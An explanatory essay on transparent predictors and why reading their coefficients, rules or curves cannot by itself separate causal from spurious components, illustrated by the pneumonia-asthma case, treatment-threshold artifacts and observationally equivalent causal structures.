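# Why Inspecting a Transparent Model Cannot by Itself Show Which Parts Are Spurious

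## Transparent predictors and what it means to inspect one

A transparent predictor is a model whose full rule, from inputs to output, a person can read. Statisticians and computer scientists build such models for decisions in medicine, lending and criminal justice, where somebody may have to defend or correct a prediction. A reviewer, either a person or an AI system, inspects the model by reading its components and judging whether anyone should rely on them. A component is any part with a readable meaning of its own: a coefficient, a rule, a curve or, in some models of images, a named concept.

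A reviewer inspecting a transparent model of death from pneumonia may find that it lowers a patient's estimated risk when the record shows a chronic illness (asthma is the best-known example). The reviewer can see exactly how large the reduction is, but still has to decide whether to trust it.

### Coefficients, rules and curves

Logistic regression predicts whether an outcome occurs. It multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. Fitting chooses the coefficients that make the observed data most likely. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes a remark that the statistician Leo Breiman heard from his biostatistician friends: "Doctors can interpret logistic regression."

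A rule list is a chain of if-then statements, and the first one that applies gives the prediction. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (2015) gives one for the passengers of the Titanic. An adult man gets a survival probability of 21%. Among the rest, a third-class passenger gets 44%, a first-class passenger 96%, and anyone else 88%. Even a list this short has to be read in order, because the 44% applies only to women and children in third class, the men being covered by the first rule. Short lists can also predict well. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that needs more than 130 factors and that US courts consult on bail and parole.

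A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each coefficient with a curve. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, write it as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is simply its probability. The link function g converts it to the scale on which contributions add up, β₀ is a baseline, and fⱼ is the curve for input xⱼ. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Because a sum of single curves cannot express how the effect of one input varies with another, Caruana and colleagues add surfaces for selected pairs:

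g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A reader can view each surface as a heat map. The pneumonia model has 46 inputs and uses ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs. The surface for one of these pairs, age and cancer, assigns the highest risk to the youngest cancer patients.

Explainable Boosting Machines build the curves from many small decision trees, while neural additive models train one small neural network per input. *BAM* (2026), which describes both, argues that such free-form curves can be hard to interpret on their own, and restricts them to compact formulas. Transparency need not reduce accuracy much on tabular data. On the pneumonia data, the GAM with pairs ranked patients slightly better than a random forest, an ensemble of trees too large to read (0.857 against 0.846, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and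 colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation, performed best at predicting quantities.

### Reading a curve aloud

Take the age curve in the pneumonia model. Its scores are log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the probability of death divided by the probability of survival. The baseline is −2.197, which corresponds to a probability of 10%, close to the share of patients in the data who died. The curve lies at −0.27 for patients under 50, crosses zero at about 70, and reaches +0.20 at age 82 and +0.35 at 86. A total score s becomes a probability by the formula

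p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

An 86-year-old whose other components all contribute zero has a total of −2.197 + 0.35 = −1.847, or a 13.6% predicted probability of death. For a 40-year-old whose other components also contribute zero, the total is −2.467 and the probability is 7.8%. Being 86 therefore multiplies the predicted odds of death by 1.42, whatever else is in the record, leaving aside the few surfaces that pair age with another feature.

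The effect has to be stated in odds because the same +0.35 changes the probability by different amounts in different patients. Suppose a second patient's high fever and very low blood pressure each add a full point. Without the age component, this patient's probability is 45%. Being 86 raises it to 54%, an increase of about nine percentage points, compared with under four for the first patient.

### What the display guarantees

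The curve on the screen is exactly the curve the computer adds up. Black boxes, which are models too complicated or too secret for anyone to read, are instead explained with a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin argues that the imitation must go wrong somewhere, since a perfect one would be the original model. A transparent predictor needs no imitation. But Rudin also points out that when researchers call these imitations "explanations", they mean accounts of how a model works, not of how the world works, and the same limit applies to a transparent predictor. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) accordingly distinguishes two kinds of transparency, one about the model's mechanism and one about causes.

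The display does not show why the association was in the data. The age curve has a small jump at 67. Caruana and colleagues noticed it only because they could read the model, and they could not tell what had produced it. Perhaps patients in the 1990s, when the data were gathered, retired at about 65 and then changed their insurance or their habits. The jump could also come from overfitting or from a correlation with another variable, measured or not. A curve's shape also depends partly on which other inputs are in the model, because adding or removing one and refitting would change some of the remaining curves.

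Coefficients have the same weakness. People usually read a coefficient as the contribution of its input with the others held constant, but *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) cautions that this reading assumes uncorrelated inputs. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) introduces a method that yields readable contributions for every prediction, and warns that practitioners may mistake its coefficients for causal evidence.

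### Reliance, causation and fitness for a use

Reading a transparent model shows whether it relies on an input, in the sense that its output changes when the input changes. Reading alone does not show whether the input causes the outcome or whether the component is safe for its intended use, though these questions are easily confused with the question of reliance.

Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, discuss a model that predicts dangerous blood clots in cancer patients. From twenty candidate inputs, its makers kept only the site of the tumour and the level of D-dimer, a protein that appears in the blood only once clotting has begun. The model plainly relies on D-dimer, but D-dimer is a sign of a clot, not a cause. This is not a defect when the model is used to choose which patients to watch closely, but a doctor could not prevent clots by lowering D-dimer.

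Whether a component is safe therefore depends on the deployment setting, meaning the population, practices and decisions involved when people use the predictions. Training data come from one or more environments, such as a single hospital or time period, and the deployment setting may differ from all of them.

### A small causal vocabulary

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) uses an example from Judea Pearl. The season affects whether a farmer runs the lawn sprinkler and whether it rains. The sprinkler and the rain each affect whether the pavement is slippery. Most of the remaining terms can be defined using these four arrows.

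A mediator is a variable through which one variable affects another, as rain carries part of the season's effect to the pavement. A confounder affects both an input and the outcome and so links them, as the season links the sprinkler and the pavement. In an invented example, the dry and wet seasons are equally long. The sprinkler runs on 90% of days in the dry season and 10% in the wet, while rain falls on 10% of days in the dry season and 90% in the wet. The pavement is slippery on 80% of days with rain alone, 30% with the sprinkler alone, 90% with both, and never with neither. The pavement is therefore slippery on 41% of the days when the sprinkler runs and 66% of the days when it does not. A logistic regression fitted to the sprinkler alone gives it a coefficient near −1.0. A reviewer would correctly conclude from this coefficient that a running sprinkler lowers the model's estimated probability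 that the pavement is slippery.

Nobody thinks sprinklers dry pavements. To learn what they do, one needs an intervention, which means setting a variable to a value from outside, as opposed to observing that it has the value. Suppose the farmer switches the sprinkler on every day regardless of the season. The arrow from season to sprinkler disappears. Write t for the season, d for the sprinkler, r for rain and s for slipperiness. The probabilities one observes factor as

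p(t, d, r, s) = p(t) · p(d | t) · p(r | t) · p(s | d, r)

and the intervention, written do(d), strikes out the factor for how the season governs the sprinkler:

p(t, r, s | do(d)) = p(t) · p(r | t) · p(s | d, r)

With the same numbers, the pavement is slippery on 60% of days if the sprinkler always runs and 40% if it never does, so the sprinkler's effect is positive even though its coefficient is −1.0. The coefficient remains useful for predicting whether the pavement is slippery as long as the farmer keeps to the old habits, but it is a bad guide to whether to turn the sprinkler on.

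A collider is a variable affected by two others, which become linked when one selects or adjusts on it. The slippery pavement is an example. Within one season the sprinkler and the rain are unrelated, but among slippery days, the sprinkler must have been on whenever it didn't rain. A prediction model can create such a link by having a collider among its inputs. *Big Data, Data Science, and Causal Inference* illustrates this with a graph in which a mother's smoking has no direct effect on whether her infant dies, but smoking and structural anomalies both lead to low birth weight. Since birth weight helps to predict death, an automatic procedure will adjust for it, which links smoking with the anomalies and, through them, with death.

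A proxy is an input that predicts the outcome because it stands in for something else. Another of Kaddour and colleagues' examples is the barometer on an espresso machine. Its reading predicts the pressure in the boiler well, but forcing the needle to zero does not change that pressure. In the pneumonia model, even the absence of a certain blood test is a proxy. It lowers a patient's risk score, probably because doctors do not order the test for people who look healthy.

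Arnold and colleagues note that any regression coefficient may reflect all or part of a causal effect, bias from confounding or from adjusting for a collider, or some mixture of these. Fitting the regression requires no assumption about which of these a coefficient reflects.

### Two senses of "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation between an input and an outcome is spurious if it is non-causal, meaning that it does not come from the input affecting the outcome. It can arise by chance or from a confounder. Many useful inputs are spurious by this standard. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both, so changing the tide would not change the brightness of the night. Yet the link is stable, and a model that predicted tides from that brightness might do reasonably well.

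Machine-learning researchers define "spurious" in several competing ways. For a reviewer deciding which components to remove, the definition that fits is that a component is spurious for a particular use when its association would make predictions wrong or misleading in that use. A reviewer who instead removed every non-causal component would lose useful predictors such as the moonlight, the barometer and the D-dimer.

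In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support*, Zapata Gonzalez (2026) simulated a factory in which batch size affects both the energy consumed and the number of workers, but the number of workers has no effect on energy. A GAM trained on 8,000 batches still relied substantially on the number of workers, and this was visible in its curves. On 8,000 further batches from the same process, the model's total error was 0.22% of the energy consumed. Zapata Gonzalez then used the model to estimate how much energy the factory would use if every batch had 300 units, changing only the batch size input. Measured against the simulated truth, the error rose to 10.2%. GAMs that followed the causal graph, and so passed the change in batch size on to everything it affects, had an error of 0.41%.

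The comparison favors the causal version because it received the correct graph, which nobody can be certain of having outside a simulation. But the curve for the number of workers was the same in both tests. It did no harm in forecasting energy use while the factory ran as before, but it was spurious for choosing a batch size.

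## How pneumonia models came to treat asthma as protective

Hospital records come without the known causal graph that Zapata Gonzalez's simulated factory had. In the mid-1990s a project at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center used such records to look for pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. The possible savings were large. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) reported that about 4.1 million Americans a year caught pneumonia outside hospital. Hospitals admitted some 1.2 million of them, at 18 to 28 times the average cost of treating a patient at home. Patients with mild cases were also more comfortable at home, and often safer, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

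The researchers had records of 14,199 adults treated as inpatients for pneumonia at 78 hospitals in 23 states between July 1987 and December 1988. About 11% of them died. Clinical experts picked 46 of more than 250 recorded findings as inputs, including age, other illnesses such as asthma, vital signs, blood tests and X-ray findings. None of the 46 recorded a treatment. The measurements were the most abnormal from the first 48 hours in hospital, so some may already have reflected the patient's care.

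Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used eight methods to train models on 9,847 of these patients and tested the models on the other 4,352. They measured how many of the patients predicted to survive had died. Among the roughly 30% of patients with the lowest predicted risk under each model, fewer than 1.5% had died. Across the range they examined, the eight error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues considered the neural network weaker in one respect, because they could not easily inspect what it had learned.

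One of the eight methods produced rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe it in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. One program generated many if-then rules, such as "if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen is above 47.5, predict low risk". A second program selected the subset with the lowest total cost of errors, where labelling a patient who died as low-risk could cost up to 80 times as much as the opposite mistake. When rules disagreed about a patient, a weighted vote decided. The clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of the "low-risk" patients to die. The rules met this target at a cost ratio of 30, when 15 of the 1,521 test patients they labelled low-risk had died. The rule sets in the 1997 comparison had between 90 and 427 rules, so a person could read one in full with some patience.

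### The rule and the doctors' explanation

Rich Caruana trained neural networks for the project. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the rule program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers showed the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. Hospitals then admit them at once, possibly to intensive care, and treat them aggressively. The doctors thought these factors together might bring asthma patients' death rate below that of other patients.

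This explanation is plausible, but nobody reports having tested it on those data. Caruana's 2017 account includes the doctors' "probably", whereas Caruana and colleagues had stated as fact in 2015 that such patients usually went straight to intensive care. The 46 inputs include neither the type of ward nor the time between first symptoms and arrival, so no analysis of those inputs could have confirmed either version. The records would also fit a different explanation, in which doctors worried about asthma admit asthmatics with mild pneumonia whom they would otherwise send home. A database of inpatients would then contain many asthmatics who were never very ill, and the rule would appear even if intensive care did not help them.

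On one of the project's datasets, the best neural network ranked patients much better than logistic regression (a score of 0.86 against 0.77), though its lead on the 14,199 inpatients was about 0.02. The networks were strong candidates for the project's planned clinical trial. But the researchers reasoned that if the rule program had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks must have done so too. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that no one had noticed. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, a network might rate pregnancy as protective. The researchers decided to go ahead only with models they could read, such as logistic regression. Its coefficient for asthma was also negative, but they could see it and change it.

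The decision meant giving up accuracy. In 2005, Cooper, Caruana and colleagues published a study of 2,287 patients from a newer dataset that included people treated at home. A neural network predicted deaths and severe complications better than the ten other models they tried, and they argued that even small gains in accuracy were likely to improve care and reduce its cost.

A model trained on a database of inpatients can only learn who dies *under hospital care*. Using it to decide whom to send home requires assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Cooper and colleagues stated this assumption in 1997, and Ambrosino and colleagues, in the other 1990s paper, listed it among the limitations of their study. If the doctors were right about asthma, the assumption fails for asthmatics. Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home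 would produce an ideal dataset, but Cooper and colleagues ruled this out as unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home.

### The same pattern in 2015

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted the GAM whose age curve appears above, using the same 14,199 patients, 46 inputs, and training-test split. They also modelled a much larger set of records from another hospital, with 195,901 patients in the training set alone, to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The scores below measure how well each model ranked the test patients.

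| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (a boosted ensemble) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The GAM with pairs performed as well as any other model in the table, and its asthma component was negative. The accuracy test could not reveal this problem because the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, and asthmatics in both groups had received the same kind of care. A model that lowers the predicted risk for asthmatics therefore ranks the test patients more accurately.

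In the GAM, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death, two patterns that the 1990s researchers had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care, and proposed to investigate before removing or editing either component. In his 2017 account, Caruana names heart disease alongside chest pain and says he believes the old neural network had learned these patterns too.

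A reviewer's explanation of the chest-pain component depends on its label, and a wrong label can lead the reviewer to the wrong mechanism even though it doesn't change the model's arithmetic. The 1997 list of inputs has "pleuritic chest pain", a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. The 2015 list has "history of chest pain", which suggests an old complaint, perhaps of the heart. Each list has 46 inputs and the other items of patient history match one for one, so these appear to be the same data under two names. Caruana's explanation, that these patients were already in regular contact with doctors, fits the second name much better than the first. The lists also disagree on blood pressure, which is systolic (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) in the 1997 list and diastolic in the 2015 list.

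The heart-rate curve is also misleading. It is roughly flat from 40 to 120 beats a minute, which suggests that every rate in that range is equally safe. When Caruana and colleagues looked into it, they found that no patient in the data had a recorded rate in that range. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero, and 91% of the patients had a zero.

Hospital practice also shaped the readmission model. Having 100 to 200 outpatient visits in the past year lowered a patient's predicted risk. Many of these patients were on dialysis and saw hospital staff once or twice a week. Newborns under two months also had a low risk score, partly because the hospital would not have discharged a baby it was worried about.

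Near the end of the paper, Caruana and colleagues warn that, because their models are intelligible, "it is tempting to interpret them causally". They claim at most that a readable model lets people ask questions about the data that they would not otherwise have thought of, and that answering these questions takes further investigation.

### An invented hospital

A small invented example shows how a correct fit can give asthma a negative coefficient. Suppose that asthmatics with pneumonia die in 20% of cases without intensive care and in 6% of cases with it. The hospital knows this and sends 95% of them to intensive care. Their overall death rate is

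0.95 × 6% + 0.05 × 20% = 6.7%

Patients without asthma all receive ordinary care, and 11% of them die. The log-odds of death are ln(0.067/0.933) = −2.63 for asthmatics and ln(0.11/0.89) = −2.09 for everyone else. A logistic regression with asthma as its only input therefore has a constant of −2.09 and an asthma coefficient equal to the difference, about −0.54, so in the model asthma multiplies the odds of death by 0.58.

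The model fits the data correctly. It predicts death rates of 6.7% for asthmatics and 11% for other patients, which are the true rates in this hospital. Ten times as many patients would give the same coefficient with a narrower margin of error. Yet asthma is dangerous here, because without intensive care an asthmatic is nearly twice as likely to die as another patient.

The coefficient depends heavily on the hospital's admission policy. Keep the two death rates for asthmatics as they are and change only the share who go to intensive care:

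| Asthmatics in intensive care | Asthmatics who die | Asthma coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | +0.70 |
| 50% | 13% | +0.19 |
| about 64% | 11% | 0 |
| 95% | 6.7% | −0.54 |
| 100% | 6% | −0.66 |

Asthma affects the risk of death directly, through the harm the disease does, and indirectly, through intensive care, which in causal terms is a mediator. The coefficient of −0.54 combines both effects, so a reviewer cannot tell from it how much each contributed.

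If the records also showed who had been in intensive care, a regression on both inputs would give asthma a coefficient of +0.70 and intensive care a coefficient of −1.37. The asthma coefficient would change from negative to positive even though the patients and their outcomes were the same. The result is this clear only because the example assumes that asthmatics inside and outside intensive care are otherwise alike, whereas real hospitals send their sickest patients there. The Pittsburgh researchers could not have run this regression because their inputs did not include treatment.

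### Treatment thresholds and the shape of a curve

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, fitted GAMs to the pneumonia data again and estimated how much each of the three histories lowered predicted risk. With the other inputs held fixed, a history of chest pain lowered the predicted odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%. For a patient whose predicted risk would otherwise be 10%, asthma lowers it to 8.2%. Reductions in odds multiply in such a model, so the same patient with all three conditions would have a predicted risk below 5%. The estimates hardly changed with the type of model or the fitting algorithm, which is good evidence that the associations are really in the records. This consistency does not help to decide whether aggressive treatment or the admission of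 milder cases explains the associations, since either would affect the records regardless of the model fitted.

Most of the paper concerns numerical inputs. Doctors often start treatment when a measurement crosses a round-number threshold. Two common scores for intensive-care patients, APACHE II and SOFA, use a cut-off of 3.5 milligrams per decilitre for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. If an effective treatment begins at a threshold, the death rates above and below it will differ, and a flexible curve can show the difference.

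The arithmetic is that of the invented hospital, repeated at every level x of a blood test:

r(x) = q(x) · r₁(x) + (1 − q(x)) · r₀(x)

Here r is the death rate in the records, q the share of patients who receive the treatment, r₁ the death rate with treatment and r₀ the rate without it. The formula assumes that treated and untreated patients at the same level are otherwise alike. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that untreated risk is 5% at level 0 and rises by 5 points per level, while treated patients die at a rate of 15% at every level. Untreated risk reaches 15% at level 2, so doctors should start treating there. If they wait until level 4 and then treat everyone, recorded risk climbs to 25% and drops abruptly to 15%. If they instead apply the threshold loosely, so that the treated share rises steadily from none at level 2 to everyone at level 6, recorded risk rises gradually from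 15% at level 2 to a peak of 20% at level 4, then falls back to 15% at level 6. Someone who took this curve at face value would think patients at level 6 were safer than patients at level 4, though without treatment the patients at level 6 would die more often (35% against 25%).

Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight cases of this sort, combining four kinds of benefit (the treatment flattens risk, caps it, lowers the blood value itself or helps everyone equally) with strict or loose adherence to a threshold. The simulations produced two kinds of artifacts, jumps and reversals of slope. The researchers call the underlying problem confounding, but they use the word more loosely than we defined it earlier, because a treatment that doctors give in response to a blood value lies on the path from that value to death.

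### Two tests for jumps and reversals

Lengerich and colleagues then built a test for each kind of artifact. Both tests start from a GAM made of small decision trees, whose curves move in small steps. Each curve is a series of thresholds t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, with a score y at each.

The jump test takes one threshold tⱼ at a time. It cuts out the piece of the staircase between the neighbouring thresholds tⱼ₋₁ and tⱼ₊₁ and puts a straight ramp in its place:

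f̃(x) = yⱼ₋₁ + (yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ₋₁) · (x − tⱼ₋₁) / (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ₋₁)

The rest of the curve, and of the model, stays as it was. The test then computes the log-likelihood ℓ of each version, that is, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the deaths and survivals that actually occurred, and takes the difference:

T = ℓ(f) − ℓ(f̃)

A ramp fits the outcomes as well as a jump if T is near zero, but the jump fits better if T is well above zero. The researchers draw 100 new samples from the data and refit on each to get a confidence interval, which helps show whether the result could be due to chance in a few patients.

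To find reversals, the test computes the slope at each threshold from the scores on either side, drops slopes that are exactly zero and keeps only the signs of the rest. A curve that rises and then falls becomes a row of pluses followed by a row of minuses. A standard changepoint method looks for where the sign changes, and the resampling again shows how stable that location is. Lengerich and colleagues keep only the peaks, where a rise turns into a fall, and discard the valleys because many blood values have a healthy middle range with danger on both sides.

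Serum sodium, the level of salt in the blood, illustrates both kinds of turn. In the intensive-care records, risk falls as sodium rises towards the healthy range of 135 to 145 milliequivalents per litre, climbs above 145, and falls again beyond 150. The test discards the first turn, a valley, and reports the second, a peak at 150.

In the pneumonia data, the clearest artifacts involve blood pressure and two waste products that build up when the kidneys fail, creatinine and blood urea nitrogen. Risk jumps when systolic pressure drops below 80. It also rises steeply as urea nitrogen goes from 30 to 40 milligrams per decilitre, more abruptly in men than in women, and then stays level up to 80. Creatinine above 5 is associated with better survival, even though it is a sign of advanced kidney failure.

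### From a shape to a treatment

The tests use only a curve's shape to find where it jumps or turns. To conclude that a treatment caused the jump or turn, Lengerich and colleagues assume that untreated risk changes smoothly. They state this assumption for urea nitrogen, writing that intrinsic risk "is likely to increase smoothly". The assumption is reasonable, since a kidney does not start to fail at a round number, but it comes from the researchers' knowledge of physiology, not from the curve. The rule of keeping peaks and discarding valleys comes from the same kind of knowledge.

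Jumps can have other causes. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that sparse data can produce them, and their resampling guards against this to some degree. The small step at 67 in the age curve, for example, may reflect retirement rather than a doctor's threshold. The way a database stores values can also produce a jump. According to the 1997 study, the pneumonia database counted urea nitrogen levels up to 29 as normal and recorded them all as zero. The steep rise that Lengerich and colleagues describe begins at 30, where the nonzero values begin. The levelling-off at 40 needs another explanation, but a reviewer can learn very little from the curve just below 30.

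Records that include treatment provide better evidence that treatment is responsible. MIMIC is a public collection of intensive-care records from one American hospital, with successive versions that span about three decades. Lengerich and colleagues used 76,540 hospitalizations from the latest version, MIMIC-IV, which shows the treatments patients received. Staff gave more water and electrolyte solutions to patients with sodium levels around 150, where risk begins to fall. In all three versions that the researchers examined, patients with levels above 155 died less often than patients at 145.

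For creatinine, the risk in MIMIC-IV is highest between 3 and 5 and then drops sharply. The use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis for very sick patients, rises steeply at 3 and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that the therapy has made the worst-affected patients safer than those with moderate values, and suggest that more patients might benefit from it. But changes in treatment and risk match less closely than they do for sodium, since the first increase in treatment comes where the range of highest risk begins. People on regular dialysis for long-standing kidney failure could also explain the drop, because they can have very high creatinine without being acutely ill, and enough of them would lower the risk at high values. Lengerich and colleagues say that firm causal conclusions will need prospective studies.

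Comparing versions of MIMIC over time reveals changes that a single curve cannot show. In the oldest version, risk rose steeply with urea nitrogen between 20 and 35, but the rise is much gentler in recent versions. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 have smoothed out, while one at 80 remains. Human biology did not change in thirty years, so changes in medical practice are a natural explanation, though the mix of patients and record-keeping may also have changed.

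Treatment can also distort a curve without leaving a jump or a peak for a reader to notice. In the invented blood test, suppose doctors treat half of the patients at every level. Recorded risk then rises in a straight line by 2.5 points per level, while untreated risk would rise by 5, so the curve understates the danger at high levels.

Neither test could have found the asthma component. Asthma is a yes-or-no input, so its curve has only two points. No patients fall between them to show whether the change is a jump or a ramp, and the slope can't reverse without a third point. Lengerich and colleagues classed the asthma effect as contrary to causation because doctors hold that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The rule had looked wrong to the Pittsburgh researchers in the 1990s for the same reason.

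## Why one fitted model is compatible with several causal structures

A fitted model depends only on how often each combination of values occurs, and different causal structures can produce the same combinations equally often. The Pittsburgh researchers distrusted the asthma rule because of medical knowledge that they would not have gained by studying the rule for longer.

Take an outcome Y and inputs X. Under the usual ways of measuring error, the best prediction for patients with inputs x is their average outcome:

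E[Y | X = x] = Σ y · p(x, y) / p(x)

The joint distribution p(x, y) is the share of patients with inputs x and outcome y. Summing it over all possible outcomes y gives p(x), the share with inputs x. The formula uses only the joint distribution and no information about which variables cause which.

Two causal structures are observationally equivalent if they produce the same joint distribution. The best model is then the same for both, with the same coefficients, so a reviewer cannot learn from it which structure produced the data. A larger sample narrows the margin of error around each coefficient but does not favour either structure. Access to the raw records does not help either, because they are a sample from that same distribution. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, accordingly write that studying interventions requires assumptions beyond those that suffice for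 studying associations.

### One slope, three structures

Suppose that X and Y are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is 0.5. At least three structures could be responsible:

- X causes Y. Then Y = 0.5X + noise, where the noise has variance 0.75.
- A hidden variable U causes both. Then X = 0.707U + noise and Y = 0.707U + noise, where each noise term has variance 0.5. The correlation is 0.707 × 0.707 = 0.5.
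- Y causes X. Then X = 0.5Y + noise, where the noise has variance 0.75.

Means, variances and correlations determine a normal distribution, so the three joint distributions are identical. The slope of a regression of Y on X is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X, which is 0.5 in every case. But the structures differ in what happens when somebody changes X.

| Structure | Fitted slope | Change in Y if someone raises X by one unit | Slope after the noise variance in X doubles |
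|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hidden U causes both | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Y causes X | 0.5 | 0 | 0.29 |

If U causes both X and Y, or if Y causes X, no arrow leads from X to Y, so an intervention that raises X does not change Y.

The last column describes a second hospital, where the other influences on X have twice the variance. If U causes both variables, the variance of X rises from 1 to 1.5 while the covariance stays at 0.5, so the slope falls to 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. If Y causes X, the variance of the other influences rises from 0.75 to 1.5, which brings the variance of X to 1.75 and the slope to 0.5/1.75, or 0.29. If X causes Y, all the variance of X comes from the other influences, so doubling it also doubles the covariance and the slope stays at 0.5. Records from both hospitals, or an experiment, could therefore separate structures that records from one hospital cannot.

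Mixtures of these structures also fit. X might lower Y by 0.2 per unit while a hidden cause adds 0.7 to the covariance, and the slope would again be 0.5. So the slope does not even show whether X raises or lowers Y.

### Two inputs

A second input adds a question about how the inputs affect each other. Let X, Z and Y all have variance 1, let X and Z have a correlation of 0.6, and let the fitted model be

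Y = 0.3X + 0.5Z + noise

Suppose that Z causes X, and both cause Y. Raising Z by one unit adds 0.5 to Y directly. It also raises X by 0.6, which adds 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 to Y. The total effect of Z, counting every path by which it reaches Y, is therefore 0.68, while the total effect of X is its coefficient, 0.3. Suppose instead that X causes Z, and that raising X by one unit raises Z by 0.6. The total effect of X is then 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, and that of Z is 0.5. The regression is the same in both cases, but the coefficient of X is its total effect in the first and only half of it in the second.

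The outcome can also come before other variables in the causal order. Three normal variables have six possible causal orders, and for each one can draw an arrow from every variable to all later ones and choose effect strengths that reproduce the same correlations.

| Causal order | Total effect of X on Y | Total effect of Z on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Z, X, Y | 0.3 | 0.68 |
| X, Z, Y | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| X, Y, Z | 0.6 | 0 |
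| Z, Y, X | 0 | 0.68 |
| Y first, then X and Z in either order | 0 | 0 |

Knowing when things happened would eliminate some rows. If both inputs were fixed before the outcome, only the first two rows remain. The date someone recorded an input is weaker evidence. For example, a laboratory can measure D-dimer before anyone diagnoses the blood clot that produced it.

Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) give a simulated case with five inputs in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*. They generated the data from a known graph in which every arrow has strength 1, then fitted a linear model that explained 94.3% of the variance in the outcome. The coefficients were 0.329, 0.323, −0.327, 0.342 and 0.334, but only the first two inputs cause the outcome. These values would be expected if the fourth and fifth inputs were effects of the outcome and the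 third were another cause of one of those effects. Subtracting the third input would then remove its contribution to that effect and leave a cleaner sign of the outcome, which would explain its negative coefficient. This is sensible for prediction, but to a reviewer all five inputs look about equally important, and the coefficients of the two causes are only about a third of the strength of the arrows in the graph.

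### The Table 2 fallacy

Epidemiologists know this problem from medical papers, where Table 2 often lists the coefficients of a single regression, including those for the treatment or exposure under study, age and sex. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) criticises the habit of reading all these coefficients in the same way.

Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the ten-year risk of stroke. Age and smoking may affect both the chance of infection and the risk of stroke, and age may affect smoking. To remove the confounding, the analyst fits

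log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ · HIV + β₂ · smoking + β₃ · age

If the graph is right and there are no other sources of bias, β₁ is the total effect of HIV on the log-odds at a given age and level of smoking. But β₂ is only a direct effect of smoking, the part that does not pass through HIV, because the model holds HIV constant. Similarly, β₃ excludes the effects of age that pass through smoking or HIV. Readers tend to interpret all three as total effects.

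Westreich and Greenland then add an unmeasured variable U that affects smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient keeps its meaning, because U affects HIV only through smoking, which is in the model. The smoking coefficient is now confounded by U. The age coefficient is also biased, because age and U both affect smoking. This makes smoking a collider, so holding it constant links age with U.

An invented example, which leaves out HIV and uses standardised units, shows how large the bias can be. Age and U are unrelated, and each raises smoking by 0.5 per unit. Smoking raises a stroke score by 0.3 and U raises it by 0.4, while age acts only through smoking. The total effect of age is therefore 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. A linear regression on age and smoking gives smoking a coefficient of 0.57, almost twice its true effect, and gives age a coefficient of −0.13. Age looks protective because, among people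 who smoke equally, the older ones tend to have less of U.

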